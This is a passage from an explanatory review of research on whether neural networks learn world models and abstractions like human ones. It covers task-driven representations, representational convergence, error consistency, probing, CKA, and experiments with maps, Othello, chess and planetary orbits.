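As a rough illustration of the method, suppose we want to know how often a robot succeeds in picking up a wet glass. We give it ten attempts and a choice of two goals, succeeding at most k times or succeeding more than k times. It must choose with its first move, going left for the low count or right for the high one. A competent robot picks the goal it is more likely to achieve. If it goes right for every k up to 6 and left from 7 on, its success rate must be about seven in ten.

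For an outcome with true probability P, the error in the extracted estimate is at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

where n is the number of subgoals the agent can handle in a row, and δ is the largest fraction by which its chance of success falls short of the best possible. With n = 101 and a perfect agent (δ = 0), the estimate for an outcome that happens 70 per cent of the time is off by at most 6.5 percentage points. For an outcome that happens 1 per cent of the time, the limit is 1.4 points, which is more than the probability itself. The agent could therefore act as if rare events never happened.

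Richens and colleagues prove that an agent that aims only at the immediate result of its next action can act perfectly without having learned any of the probabilities. To choose the better of two doors, for example, it needs to know which is better, but not how good either of them is.

Their main proof assumes that the agent sees the whole state of its environment and never acts at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions and shows that a smaller range of goals is enough, although the model recovered from an agent that acts at random is less accurate.

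These results support the premise that tasks determine which distinctions improve a model's performance, but they don't show which variables the model uses to represent those distinctions. A model that predicts where and when the ball lands could record the ball's height and speed, or it could record the landing place and time directly. Each pair can be calculated from the other, so no set of questions about this fall favours either pair, although only height and speed seem like what a person would call properties of the ball.

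### Do learners drop the distinctions that do not pay?

Value equivalence defines which distinctions a learner may ignore, but it creates no incentive to ignore them, because the true model is always acceptable. A learner will drop useless distinctions only if keeping them has some disadvantage, or if its learning method favours simple solutions.

Yildirim and Paul describe work by Mark Ho and colleagues suggesting that people plan a route through a maze using a simplified mental version that includes only some of its walls, because including every wall would take effort without improving the route. A network of limited size faces a similar constraint, so its training objective matters. Grimm and colleagues show that a limited model trained to predict everything as well as it can may miss a solution that would have been perfect for the task.

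Zhang and colleagues treat the input (say, the pixels of a video) and the hidden variables behind it (the ball's height and speed) as strings of bits. They define a function's complexity as the largest number of bits it has to multiply together, and they study a learner that prefers solutions with the lowest total complexity. They prove that, for a single task, going straight from the input to the answer is never more complex than working out the hidden variables first. With only one task, the preference for simple solutions therefore does not favor working out the height and speed.

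With many tasks, the learner can work out the hidden variables once and use them every time. This is sure to be the simpler solution when

total complexity saved across all tasks > d²

where d is the number of hidden bits. If there are ten hidden bits and each task saves four units of complexity, 26 tasks are enough.

The mix of tasks also matters. If the tasks are a uniform random sample of all possible functions, every adequate representation is equally complex on average, so the hidden variables have no advantage. But if simple functions of the hidden variables are even slightly more common, the simplest solution recovers those variables, except for their order and signs, as the number of tasks approaches infinity. The proof requires some tasks whose correct answer is simply the value of a hidden variable, although Zhang and colleagues suspect that this condition is often unnecessary.

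Simplicity also depends on the network. Zhang and colleagues trained a transformer, the architecture behind most language models, to continue simulated paths of thrown and colliding objects. It made almost no errors in training but did worse on objects with unfamiliar speeds and sizes, much like the tabletop rule on the cliff. They then replaced some of the network's standard processing functions with ones that either pass a number on unchanged or square it. The new network fitted the training data equally well but made smaller errors on the unfamiliar objects. A thrown ball's height depends on the square of the time, so a network that can square numbers directly may be less likely to learn an approximation that works only near the training data. These experiments were small, but they clearly show the same tasks leading to different abstractions under different learning methods.

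In *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026) test whether successful agents have accurate models. They trained three kinds of agent on simple simulated problems, such as swinging a pole upright on a moving cart. Each agent contains a model that predicts how its internal summary of the scene will change as it acts. They ran this model ahead on its own and compared its predictions with the summaries the agent formed from what actually happened. A perfect match scores 100 per cent.

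On the cart problem, a version of the agent TD-MPC2 that received the exact positions and speeds earned a reward of 878, and a version that received single images plus the true speeds earned 865. Predictions 30 steps ahead scored 83 per cent for the first version and 5 per cent for the second.

TD-MPC2 can do well with a poor predictive model because its other parts, which estimate future reward and suggest actions, make up for the model's errors. When Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider removed these parts and planned with the predictive model alone, the image-based agents did much worse on the cart and on a pendulum. Another version of TD-MPC2, trained on 30 tasks, showed no correlation between its reward on a task and the accuracy of its predictions there.

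Value equivalence would lead us to expect this, and it does not contradict Richens and colleagues. Their theorem requires an agent that can pursue many goals in the same environment, and the cart agent has only one goal. They also locate the world model in the agent's choices as a whole, not in the component its engineers call the world model.

But the experiment is weaker evidence that learners drop distinctions *because* they do not help with the task. Speed matters a great deal when balancing a pole, yet the agents that worked from images alone still represented it poorly. A single image does not show speed, so they had to infer it from several, which is hard. Some of what a model leaves out is useful information it failed to learn.

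### Do human tasks reward human distinctions?

Even when a model's data come from people, its task may reward different distinctions from the ones people need. For example, a model that predicts video frames has to predict colours that a fielder can ignore when catching a ball. Zhang and colleagues note that representing what an image means makes it easier to answer questions about its contents, but can make it harder to predict the brightness of a particular pixel. On this premise, training on human-view data is a human-like task only if the objective rewards roughly what a person would need to know.

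A reader of *Testing the natural abstraction hypothesis* points out that abstractions differ between languages, cultures and academic fields, even though people's brains are nearly identical. We would expect academic fields to differ in this way if tasks matter. But the differences between fields also mean that "human tasks" must refer here to things almost everyone does, such as reaching, pouring and guessing what a friend wants.

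A harder case for this premise is a folk belief that is wrong everywhere, such as the belief that a ball keeps curving after it leaves a curved tube. No everyday task rewards this belief. Tasks might explain why it survives, since people seldom gain anything by correcting it. Richens and colleagues' theorem allows this, because it does not require an agent to be right about rare events. But if a mistake has no consequences, the tasks do not favour it over other mistakes, so people should make many different ones, yet many people make the same one.

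Something else must explain the mistake about curved tubes, perhaps the way human minds generalise from other cases. A machine given human tasks but with a different inductive bias could then share the folk beliefs that work locally, yet have different false beliefs about the tubes, or none. So the argument from tasks predicts resemblance where folk theories are useful, but gives little basis for predicting whether a machine will share their errors.

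### The case for convergence

The opposing view is that good models end up alike whatever their tasks. Huh and colleagues give three reasons to expect this. The first is their multitask argument, that each added task leaves fewer possible solutions. The second is that a larger network is more likely to find the best solution if there is one. The third is that networks tend towards simple solutions, a tendency they think grows with size.

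The multitask argument is essentially the one Grimm and colleagues make about value equivalence, so both sides agree that more tasks mean fewer acceptable models. They disagree about whether real training tasks come close to leaving just one. *Disentangling Representations through Multi-task Learning* gives a condition for leaving just one, which is that the tasks together have to span the whole space of variables behind the data. For example, even a million questions about where balls land would not reveal the balls' mass.

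Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models and found that those that could do more tasks were more alike. They also compared vision models with language models, using captioned pictures. For each picture, they took the pictures that a vision model places nearest to it and the captions that a language model places nearest to its caption, then counted how many of these pictures and captions matched. The score is the average fraction that matched, from 0 to 1.

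Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, repeated this with newer models, using the ten nearest neighbours among 1,024 pairs. Chance would give a score of about 0.01. In a detailed comparison of two models on short, noisy Wikipedia captions, the best score was 0.14. Scores rose above 0.3 with captions that people wrote to describe the pictures. Two vision models, or two language models, scored about 0.5 when compared with each other.

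Koepke and colleagues had earlier found that newer language models no longer became more like vision models as they improved. Herbst and colleagues found that the trend returned when the captions were detailed and accurate. With such captions, the correlation across 21 language models between resemblance to a vision model and score on a broad knowledge test was 0.66. Skill at mathematical word problems did not correlate significantly with resemblance. This pattern fits the argument from tasks at least as well as general convergence, since knowing about the visible world helps a model with captions and skill at arithmetic does not.

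These scores measure only the local agreement that the "Aristotelian" view allows. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) reports that, even locally, models do not show the same agreement on how far apart neighbouring items are. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that convergence on local, task-relevant structure would not justify claims about a single structure of reality.

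People choose what to photograph and what to say about it, so pictures and captions both record things that people notice, at the scale of everyday life. Two models that learn from them may agree because of the world's structure or because of this shared selection, and we cannot tell which by comparing the models.

The natural abstraction hypothesis is a bolder claim about the world itself. In *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021), John Wentworth starts from the fact that most details of a thing make no difference far away from it. A ball contains an enormous number of atoms, but someone across the room can predict nearly all its effects from its size, mass, position and motion. Wentworth hypothesizes that such short summaries are the concepts people use, and that a wide variety of minds would learn approximately the same ones.

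If so, people's tasks did not create the concept of a ball, and almost any learner that deals with balls from a distance would acquire it. But dealing with balls from a distance is itself a condition on the learner's tasks. A model that predicts how the molecules in the ball's rubber bind together doesn't meet that condition, so the hypothesis gives no reason to expect it to form the same concept.

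*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) proves a more limited version. It considers two agents that make identical predictions about the same observations but explain them with different hidden variables, and gives conditions under which one agent's variable must be a function of the other's, so that the two agents can translate. Roughly, the variable has to account for everything the separate parts of the data have in common, and each part has to be enough to reveal it. The bias of a coin meets both conditions if you toss it thousands of times and split the tosses in half. You can work out the bias from either half, and once you know it, you can learn nothing more about one half from the other. The result still holds if the conditions are only approximately met.

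The proof assumes that the two agents agree in their predictions. A model of kitchens and a model of planetary orbits have different observations, so the theorem does not guarantee that one could be translated into the other.

Akarsh Kumar, Jeff Clune, Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley raise a different objection in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025). They studied small networks that each draw a single picture, such as a skull. Visitors to a website had bred some of these networks over many generations by choosing images they liked. Kumar and colleagues then used ordinary training to teach other networks to draw almost identical pictures. Changing one connection in the bred skull network opened or closed the mouth, while changing a connection in the trained one usually just distorted the picture. They call the trained network's representation "fractured" because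 it handles things that belong together, such as the two halves of a face, in unconnected pieces.

So two networks can give the same answers with very different internal representations, and the difference can come from how they learned. But drawing one picture is a single task, and Huh and colleagues would also expect representations to vary when networks learn only one task. Large models learn far more tasks, and Kumar and colleagues leave open how fractured those models' representations are.

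### Few tasks and many

The two sides make similar predictions in some conditions and opposite ones in others.

| Training | If tasks decide | If good models converge |
|---|---|---|
| Few tasks | Models differ, and each keeps what its own tasks need | Models may differ, because little constrains them |
| Many tasks, all from everyday life | Models share rules that work locally and fail elsewhere | Models agree, and folk errors fade as they improve |
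| Many everyday tasks for one model, many scientific tasks for another | Models agree only where their tasks overlap | Models become more alike as they improve |

Both sides accept that models trained on few tasks may differ, as Huh and colleagues concede for narrow systems. But Wentworth's hypothesis implies that even a fairly narrow model should use familiar concepts if it deals with ordinary objects from the outside.

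Both sides expect models that share many tasks to form similar representations. Park (2026), in *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, finds that training on several tasks at once makes models of a city map more alike even when they have no tasks in common. This similarity cannot show which side is right, because all of Park's models learn about the same cities.

A better test is to train one model on many everyday tasks and another on many scientific tasks, then test both on something neither set covers, such as the cliff. If the tasks determine what a model represents, the everyday model should treat the cliff like a tall table, and the scientific model should make a different mistake or none. If good models converge regardless of their tasks, both models' predictions should come closer to scaling with the square root of the height as the models improve.

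## How to tell whether a model's world model resembles a human one

Suppose a model trained on everyday video treats a cliff like a tall table and predicts that a ball going off it will land much too close to the cliff's base. We can't call that a human mistake until someone has asked people the same question. Even if people gave the same answer, they and the model might have reached it in different ways.

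### Accuracy, agreement and mechanism

A model can be right about the world (accuracy), give the answers that people give (agreement), or reach its answers the way people do (mechanism), and it can do any of these without the others. A video game's physics engine would accurately predict the path of a ball leaving a C-shaped tube, so it would disagree with the third of McCloskey's students who drew a curving path. A stored table of those students' answers would agree with them perfectly but would not produce those answers the way they did. Two people who both judge a stack of blocks by noisy mental simulation share a mechanism, but they may not agree on every item because the noise differs.

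Researchers disagree about how much Centaur's match with human behaviour proves. Centaur is a language model fine-tuned on people's responses in psychology experiments, and it predicts human behaviour across many kinds of task. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) objects that Centaur was trained to do this, so its success need not reflect a mechanism shared with people. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that Centaur cannot lead to a unified theory of cognition because it provides no account of cognitive mechanisms.

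Folk theories show up most clearly in shared mistakes, so the first test is whether the model agrees with people, including where people are wrong. The mechanism behind the model's answers also matters because it determines what the model will predict in untested situations.

### Surprise as prediction error

In a violation-of-expectation test, researchers show a subject a possible and an impossible version of an event and check which surprises the subject more. They measure a video model's surprise by its prediction error instead of looking time.

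Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025), in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, apply the test to V-JEPA, a model from Meta that learns by filling in hidden parts of videos. V-JEPA does not predict the missing pixels. It predicts the internal representation that the missing part would produce. In the test, the model receives some frames and predicts the representation of the next few. It then receives the real frames and forms their actual representation. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the predicted numbers and a₁, a₂ and so on the actual ones, then

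surprise = |p₁ − a₁| + |p₂ − a₂| + …

The researchers repeat this throughout each clip and average the results. They then compare two clips that match except for the impossible event:

score = average surprise at the impossible clip − average surprise at the possible clip

Any score above zero counts as correct, however small. On one set of simulated clips, V-JEPA's average surprise was about 0.57, and the gap between impossible and possible clips was only about 0.008. A gap that small can still be reliable if the clips in a pair are otherwise identical. On a harder set of clips, *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* (Su, LeGris and colleagues, 2025) found that surprise rose and fell in almost the same way for both members of a pair, which makes the result very sensitive to noise.

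Some clips can also be judged correctly without any knowledge of objects. When Garrido and colleagues tested untrained networks, they averaged 58 per cent on one test of whether objects fall without support, where guessing would give 50. For each model and physical principle, the researchers also chose the number of context frames that gave the best score. This shows what a model can do under favourable conditions, but it makes the scores higher than they would be with a setting fixed in advance.

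A model can get the right answer because of something elsewhere in the picture. In *Probing Where Surprise Happens*, Xu and Cai (2026) marked where and when each impossible event became visible and measured surprise only there. For a model partly trained on video from infants' head cameras, this changed the result on 43 of 150 pairs. In 19 of those, the model passed the ordinary test but was not more surprised by the impossible event at the place where it happened. *LeWorldModel* (2026) uses some clips in which an object suddenly changes colour and others in which it jumps to a random place. A model that reacts equally to both may just be registering sudden change.

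A failed test can also be misleading. *IntPhys 2* (2025) describes a scene in which a ball goes behind a screen and should reappear almost 200 frames later. V-JEPA's measured surprise was no higher when the ball failed to reappear than when it did, perhaps because the model could not use information from so far back. We can learn little from this about whether V-JEPA predicts that hidden objects persist over shorter times.

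These tests are weak at detecting folk theories mainly because most of them cover principles on which folk physics is correct, such as the persistence of objects. A more informative pair of clips would show a ball leaving a curved tube, going straight in one clip and continuing to curve in the other. If a model has the folk belief that the ball keeps curving, its surprise score should be higher for the straight path, which is the real one. To compare the model with people, researchers would have to show people the same clips instead of asking them about still diagrams.

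### Measuring shared mistakes

*Beyond accuracy* (Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020) introduced error consistency to compare people's mistakes with those of image-recognition networks. It measures how much more often two subjects get the same items right and wrong than they would by chance, given their accuracies.

Suppose a person and a model each watch 100 clips and say whether two objects will touch.

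| | Model right | Model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person right | 60 | 14 | 74 |
| Person wrong | 13 | 13 | 26 |
| Total | 73 | 27 | 100 |

They are both right or both wrong on 73 clips, so the observed agreement is 73 per cent. Much of this would occur even if their mistakes were unrelated. By chance, both would be right on 0.74 × 0.73, or 54 per cent, and both wrong on 0.26 × 0.27, or 7 per cent. The expected agreement is therefore 61 per cent. Error consistency is a statistic called kappa:

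kappa = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected) = (0.73 − 0.61) / (1 − 0.61) ≈ 0.31

A kappa of 0 means that the two subjects' errors overlap no more than expected by chance, and 1 means that they get exactly the same items wrong. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meven and colleagues, 2025) explains how to read the values in between. When two subjects are equally accurate, kappa is the same as if one had copied the other's result on that fraction of items and answered the rest independently. Here, the kappa is the same as if the model had copied the person's result on about 31 clips. In image recognition, kappa between people and models usually lies between 0.15 and 0.45, according to *LAION-C* (2025).

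Some researchers compute kappa from the yes/no answers themselves, which gives a different number. With only two possible answers, two subjects who are both wrong have given the same answer, so the observed agreement is still 73 per cent. But if each says "yes" about half the time, the expected agreement is only 50 per cent:

kappa = (0.73 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.46

In this version, accuracy alone can raise the score. Two subjects with the same accuracies and completely unrelated mistakes would agree 61 per cent of the time and score 0.22. *Human-Level Accuracy, Non-Human Strategies* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses the yes/no version to compare video models with people, so we can't compare its figure of 0.48 with the image-recognition range.

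A gap in accuracy between the person and the model limits how high error consistency can be. If the person is right 95 per cent of the time and the model 70 per cent, kappa cannot exceed 0.22, even if the model misses every item the person misses. The measure is also noisy. Klein and colleagues find that even with 400 items, the 95 per cent confidence interval is about 0.2 wide. With 100 clips it would be roughly twice as wide, so the true value in the example could be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.5.

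For questions with more than two possible answers, error consistency also doesn't capture which wrong answer was given. If a person predicts that a ball will keep curving to the left and a model predicts that it will swerve to the right, they count as agreeing because both are wrong. Researchers looking for folk physics therefore have to compare the predicted paths themselves.

Shared mistakes do not prove a shared mechanism. Geirhos and colleagues point out that two different sorting programs always produce the same sorted list. But if two subjects' mistakes overlap no more than chance would predict, that is good evidence that the subjects work differently. In their study, networks' mistakes barely matched people's on two of three kinds of altered picture, although the networks matched each other more closely than people did.

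### Reading a model's internal activity

To study a model's mechanism, researchers have to look inside it, and they usually begin with a probe, which tries to predict a quantity, such as a ball's direction, from the network's activity. If the probe succeeds, the activity contains information about direction, but the network may not use it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) warns that a probe may pick up something that only correlates with the quantity of interest, and that a powerful enough probe can succeed by exploiting noise.

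*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) shows that in networks that count objects in pictures, a probe can sometimes read the count from activity that does not affect the answer. Near the end of these networks, probes could read the count from the activity for the objects, but replacing that activity with activity from another picture did not change the answer. In the middle, the same replacement did change the answer, even though probes could read little about the count there.

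The choice of probe also affects which model scores higher. In *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?*, Punzo, Caselli and colleagues (2026) tested V-JEPA and VideoMAE, which learns by restoring missing pixels. With a simple probe that takes a weighted sum of the model's activity, V-JEPA scored 48 per cent on telling possible from impossible events and VideoMAE scored 31. With a more powerful probe that could track changes over time, VideoMAE scored 74 per cent and V-JEPA 65. The researchers also trained the powerful probe on randomly assigned labels to check whether it could score well when there was no real relationship to find.

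A better test is to change the model's activity and observe how its behaviour changes. In *Representation biases*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) treat a pattern of activity as representing something only if researchers can reliably read the information from it and altering the pattern changes behaviour in the expected way.

*Interpreting Physics in Video World Models* (Joseph, Garrido and colleagues, 2026) combines both methods. In V-JEPA 2, the successor to V-JEPA, a probe for a ball's direction and a probe for impossible events both begin to work about a third of the way through the network. The two probes rely on almost unrelated patterns of activity, which suggests that the network, unlike a physics engine, does not reuse its direction variable to determine whether an event is possible. Both probes do depend on some of the same processing, however. When the researchers suppressed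 part of that processing, performance on physics and timing tasks fell sharply, while recognition of still images hardly changed.

Joseph and colleagues take this as evidence against a general physics engine in the network. But they trained probes to judge which events were possible, so this is not direct evidence about how the network makes predictions.

### Comparing whole representations

Instead of looking for one quantity, researchers can compare everything that two systems represent. A popular measure is centred kernel alignment, or CKA. Both systems process the same items, such as a set of pictures. For each system, researchers subtract the average activity and calculate how similar its activity is for every pair of items. If A(i, j) is the similarity of items i and j in one system and B(i, j) their similarity in the other, then

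CKA = Σ A(i, j) B(i, j) / √( Σ A(i, j)² × Σ B(i, j)² )

where Σ means a sum over all pairs. CKA is 1 when the two sets of similarities match up to scale. The second system can be a brain, since the formula needs only a record of activity for each item.

Raw similarity scores can be much too high. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* shows that for unrelated representations, CKA is roughly the number of units divided by the number of items. With 100 independent units and 1,000 items, it is about 0.1, and networks with more units score higher. Researchers often compare every layer (stage of processing) of one network with every layer of another and report the best match, which inflates the score further. To correct for this, they can shuffle the items in one system many times, recalculate the score each time, and count only similarity beyond what the shuffled data produce. After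 this correction, most of the apparent CKA convergence between models disappeared.

Similarity scores can also be too low. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) shows that irrelevant noise can lower the CKA between otherwise identical representations. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) proves that CKA can approach zero for networks that compute the same function.

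A more basic difficulty is that easily computed features can dominate the comparison. Lampinen and colleagues describe a network that learned to perform one simple and one complicated classification perfectly. The simple one accounted for over half the variation in the network's activity, and the complicated one for about 5 per cent. On a measure closely related to CKA, this network looked very similar to one trained only on the simple classification and very different from one trained only on the complicated one. A video model might likewise resemble a human brain because both represent size and colour strongly, even if they represent what keeps a ball moving in completely different ways.

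### Testing how a model generalises

Vafa and colleagues developed the inductive bias probe to avoid having to interpret a network's activity. It is a behavioural test of how a model extends a few new examples to other cases.

The researcher proposes a world model, which assigns every input to a state. For a toy that moves along a row of squares, the input could be a list of moves and the state the square where the toy ends up. "Right, left, right" and "right" are different inputs but lead to the same state. The researcher then gives each state a random label, 0 or 1, and fine-tunes the AI model on a small set of inputs labelled with their states' labels. The fine-tuned model predicts labels for other inputs. The researcher repeats the process with many new sets of labels, starting from the original AI model each time.

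If the model thinks in terms of squares, it should give the same label to inputs that lead to the same square, and should not consistently do so for inputs that lead to different ones. Two scores measure this. Let m(x) be the fine-tuned model's prediction for input x. Then

R-IB = probability that m(x) = m(x′), when x and x′ are in the same state

D-IB = 1 − probability that m(x) = m(x′), when x and x′ are in different states

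R-IB measures whether the model gives the same answer for inputs that share a state, and D-IB measures whether it gives different answers for inputs in different states. Both are necessary, because a model that always answers 0 has a perfect R-IB but a D-IB of zero. With random labels, two different states share a label about half the time, so even an ideal learner has a D-IB of about 0.5. Vafa and colleagues report results on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than an uninformative model.

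States such as the positions and speeds of planets vary continuously, so two inputs rarely share exactly the same state. For such states, Vafa and colleagues measure how well one can predict the model's output for one input from its output for another. They compare the result with the same measure for an ideal learner that receives the true state.

The method can also help identify a model's abstractions. Vafa and colleagues calculate D-IB separately for pairs of states that allow the same next moves and pairs that do not. If D-IB is lower for pairs that allow the same moves, the model is probably grouping states by the moves they allow and ignoring other differences.

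A low score shows that the model does not generalise according to the proposed states, but it does not show why. The cause may be the training tasks or the learning method. The learning method can matter because Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, obtained different world models of planetary motion by changing how a network receives positions and how many past positions it can use.

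The proposed world model does not have to be true, so researchers could use the same method to look for a folk theory. For example, one ball could leave a curved tube and another a straight tube, at the same position and with the same speed and direction. The balls are then in the same state in Newtonian physics, but in different states under the impetus theory, because the first ball still has a curving impetus. A model would have a folk-like bias if its generalisations fit the impetus states better than the Newtonian ones, provided that it is not just reacting to how the tubes look.

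### What a convincing demonstration would need

To show that a video model shares the folk belief about curved tubes, researchers would have to give people and the model the same clips and the same task, because people's errors change when the task does. The model's predicted paths would have to curve in the same direction as people's, and more often for the spiral tube than for the C-shaped one. People also differ from one another, so the fair standard is whether the model's mistakes predict a person's as well as another person's do. Klein and colleagues recommend at least 1,000 trials for each subject, with accuracy around 75 per cent.

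The model should also avoid the mistake in the cases where people avoid it. People often predict that a ball leaving a curved tube will keep curving, but they do better when the problem is about water leaving a curved garden hose. If a model got the ball wrong and the water right, without having trained on people's answers to either problem, the match would be hard to dismiss as a coincidence.

To get evidence about mechanism, researchers would need to find activity in the model that represents a ball's leftover tendency to curve after it leaves a curved tube. The predicted path should bend more when they strengthen this activity and less when they weaken it, while predictions about balls from straight tubes should stay much the same.

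Even then, the belief might come from the learning method rather than human-like tasks, so researchers would also have to vary the network design and the training tasks separately.

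## Controlled experiments with maps, board games and planetary orbits

Researchers can most easily separate the effects of training tasks from those of the learning method in a small artificial world whose rules they know exactly, such as a flat map of cities, a board game or a set of simulated solar systems. Household video is harder to use because nobody can write down everything it contains.

### A map learned from questions about it

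Park took the coordinates of 5,075 real cities and gave each city a random number as its name, so that the names gave no clue to location. Small transformers then learned to complete lines of text about the cities, such as a statement that the distance between city 865 and city 4879 is 769. The networks never received the coordinates.

There were seven tasks. Four involved calculating a number: the distance between two cities, the angle formed by three cities, the area of a triangle, and the perimeter of a larger shape. One involved finding the compass direction from one city to another. The last two involved determining whether a city lies inside a shape formed by other cities, and whether two lines between cities cross.

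Each task leaves some properties of the map undetermined. Rotating the map changes no distances, so a network trained only on distances cannot learn which way is north. Compass directions show which way is north, but they stay the same if the map doubles in size. Areas stay the same if the map becomes twice as wide and half as tall. Stretching the map in one direction never moves a city into or out of a shape drawn on it. If tasks determine which distinctions a network makes, networks trained on different tasks should represent the cities differently.

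The training task did change how the networks represented the cities, but not in the way this reasoning suggests. Park plotted each network's internal activity with one point per city. Training on angles produced a sheet, compass directions produced separate fragments, the "inside" task produced a diffuse cloud, and distances produced long threads. The distance network was the least like the others. Yet distances determine everything about a map except its orientation and whether it is a mirror image, so that network should have been more likely than most to form something map-like.

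A representation must therefore depend on more than the information its task requires. Networks trained on the same task also differed when they started from different random connections. Park suggests that some combinations of task and architecture may cause training to proceed in unusual ways.

A probe would not have revealed most of this variety, because it could read out the cities' coordinates well in every network that learned its task. A simple probe can undo any rotation or stretching, and it ignores whatever else the network represents.

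Networks trained on two tasks were much more alike than networks trained on one. On the CKA scale, where 1 is a perfect match, some pairs of single-task networks scored as low as 0.48. Networks trained on two tasks averaged about 0.85 even when they had no task in common, and a third task added little in the later layers. Park compared 256 numbers per city across more than 4,000 cities, so unrelated networks would score about 0.06 at most by chance.

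Longer training cannot explain them either, because every network trained on 42 million lines in total. The two-task networks had twice as many different lines to learn from, which may have helped. The results are still good evidence for the multitask argument that each added task leaves fewer workable representations, but they come from an easy case, since two numbers per city are enough to answer every question about this world.

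One task, judging whether lines cross, could be learned only alongside another. Networks trained on it alone never did better than guessing, but they succeeded when they were also trained on any one of the other tasks. Park suspects that the second task gave the network usable positions for the cities, which it could then use to judge crossings. A network trained on all seven tasks learned them all, and a plot of its activity looked like a map of the world.

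Park then tested whether this network could add 100 invented cities in the Atlantic, collectively called Atlantis, to its map. A person who learns how far a new town is from three familiar ones can place it on a mental map and then say which direction it lies in. After fine-tuning on distances to Atlantis, the network could answer questions about those distances, but it got no better at the other tasks. Fine-tuning on angles improved its answers about Atlantis on every task.

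Including distance also hurt performance when Park fine-tuned the network on pairs of tasks. The network did worse after these pairs than it would have after fine-tuning on the better of the two tasks alone. A probe trained on the other cities then misplaced Atlantis by nearly ten times as much as it did after fine-tuning on pairs without distance. A network that had Atlantis in its data from the start placed it as accurately as any other city, so Atlantis's location did not cause the error.

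Park calls distance a "divergent" task because a network trained on it alone forms a representation unlike those formed for the other tasks. Fine-tuning on one task generally helped less with another when the two tasks' single-task representations were less alike. This is only a correlation, found in small networks with one architecture, although a network with about four times as many connections had the same trouble with distance. The finding suggests that a network can answer every question from what looks like a single map without updating that map when it learns something new.

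### Boards that allow the same moves

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board, and each new disc flips the lines of opposing discs that it traps. Vafa and colleagues trained five kinds of network on 20 million games, written as lists of the squares played. The lists do not record which discs flipped, so to track the board, a network must infer it from the moves. After training, each network's top prediction for the next move was legal more than 99 per cent of the time.

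A network could achieve this without keeping track of the whole board. Vafa and colleagues used their inductive bias probe to find out what the networks tracked. The table shows how well each network distinguished different boards, where 1 is a perfect score.

| Network | Boards with the same legal moves | Boards with different legal moves |
|---|---|---|
| RNN | 0.52 | 0.80 |
| LSTM | 0.52 | 0.61 |
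| Transformer | 0.46 | 0.63 |
| Mamba | 0.49 | 0.73 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.55 | 0.69 |

Every network was worse at telling boards apart when the boards allowed the same moves. In another test, the researchers fine-tuned Mamba networks to write out the board. The networks often got some squares wrong, but the wrong board frequently allowed exactly the same moves as the right one.

The training task rewards a network for grouping together boards that have the same legal moves, because it only needs to know which squares are open to the player to predict a legal next move. A person trying to win cares about much more, such as who holds the corners.

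The same pattern appeared in a simpler world, a row of five squares where an agent steps left, steps right or stays put. The three middle squares all allow the same moves, and the networks confused them with each other more than they confused squares that allow different moves. But the middle squares are also closer together, about 1.3 squares apart on average compared with 2.3 for pairs that allow different moves, so a network that was sometimes off by one square would produce the same pattern. Othello boards with the same legal moves may likewise resemble each other in other ways.

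The merging was also far from complete. After training on Othello games, a transformer could learn to identify which player had more discs with 96 per cent accuracy, compared with 75 per cent without that training. The legal moves alone do not determine who is ahead, so the transformer must have retained a good deal more information about the board.

A network that remembered only the current legal moves would soon fail at its training task, because two boards that allow the same moves now may allow different ones a turn later. On the row of squares, an agent on the second square and an agent on the fourth can both step left. After that step, the agent that started on the second square is at the end of the row and can't step left again, but the other agent can. A network that treated the two starting squares as the same couldn't tell which agent could step left again.

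Transformers can look back at the whole list of moves at every step. Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, argue that they therefore have no built-in incentive to summarize the past in a compact state. Recurrent networks, such as the RNN and the LSTM, must carry forward a summary of fixed size.

The results for the row of squares fit this argument. All five networks always chose a legal move, but the LSTM scored 0.78 for treating identical positions alike and 0.92 for telling different ones apart. The transformer scored 0.48 and 0.68. Both had the same data and task, so the difference came from the architecture. But in Othello, neither kind of network had a clear advantage.

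Teoh and colleagues changed the training objective instead. They trained a transformer to predict the next item in a sequence and to make its next internal state predictable from its current state and that item. They prove that if a network meets both goals perfectly, its internal state must contain everything about the past that helps to predict the future. In experiments, their method produced more compact representations and better accuracy on later tasks than ordinary training.

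Experiments with chess show how much the training data and objective can matter. Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, trained 24 transformers of the same design on six collections of games, using four objectives. They then played legal moves against each network to see whether it would reply with an illegal one. Random moves led to an illegal reply 82 per cent of the time from a network trained on 500,000 high-quality games, and 11 per cent of the time from one trained on 16 million games from an online chess site. Training a network on the same 16 million games to spread its predictions evenly over all legal moves, instead of predicting the move actually played, raised the figure to 91 per cent.

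None of the networks had fully learned the rules. One trained on 10 million random games made an illegal move 17 per cent of the time when its opponent played the moves to which the network assigned the highest probability, and 97 per cent of the time when its opponent chose moves to provoke a mistake.

Balogh and Jelasity also trained probes to read the board from the networks' activity. In most of the networks, this board had no causal effect on the next move. In several earlier studies of Othello networks, researchers had argued that such boards do affect the moves, so the effect may depend on the game or on how the network was trained.

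### Accurate orbits, meaningless forces

Unlike the rules of Othello, which people invented, the laws of planetary motion had to be discovered, and that took a long time. Vafa and colleagues used these laws to test whether a network that predicts planets' positions would learn the forces that move the planets.

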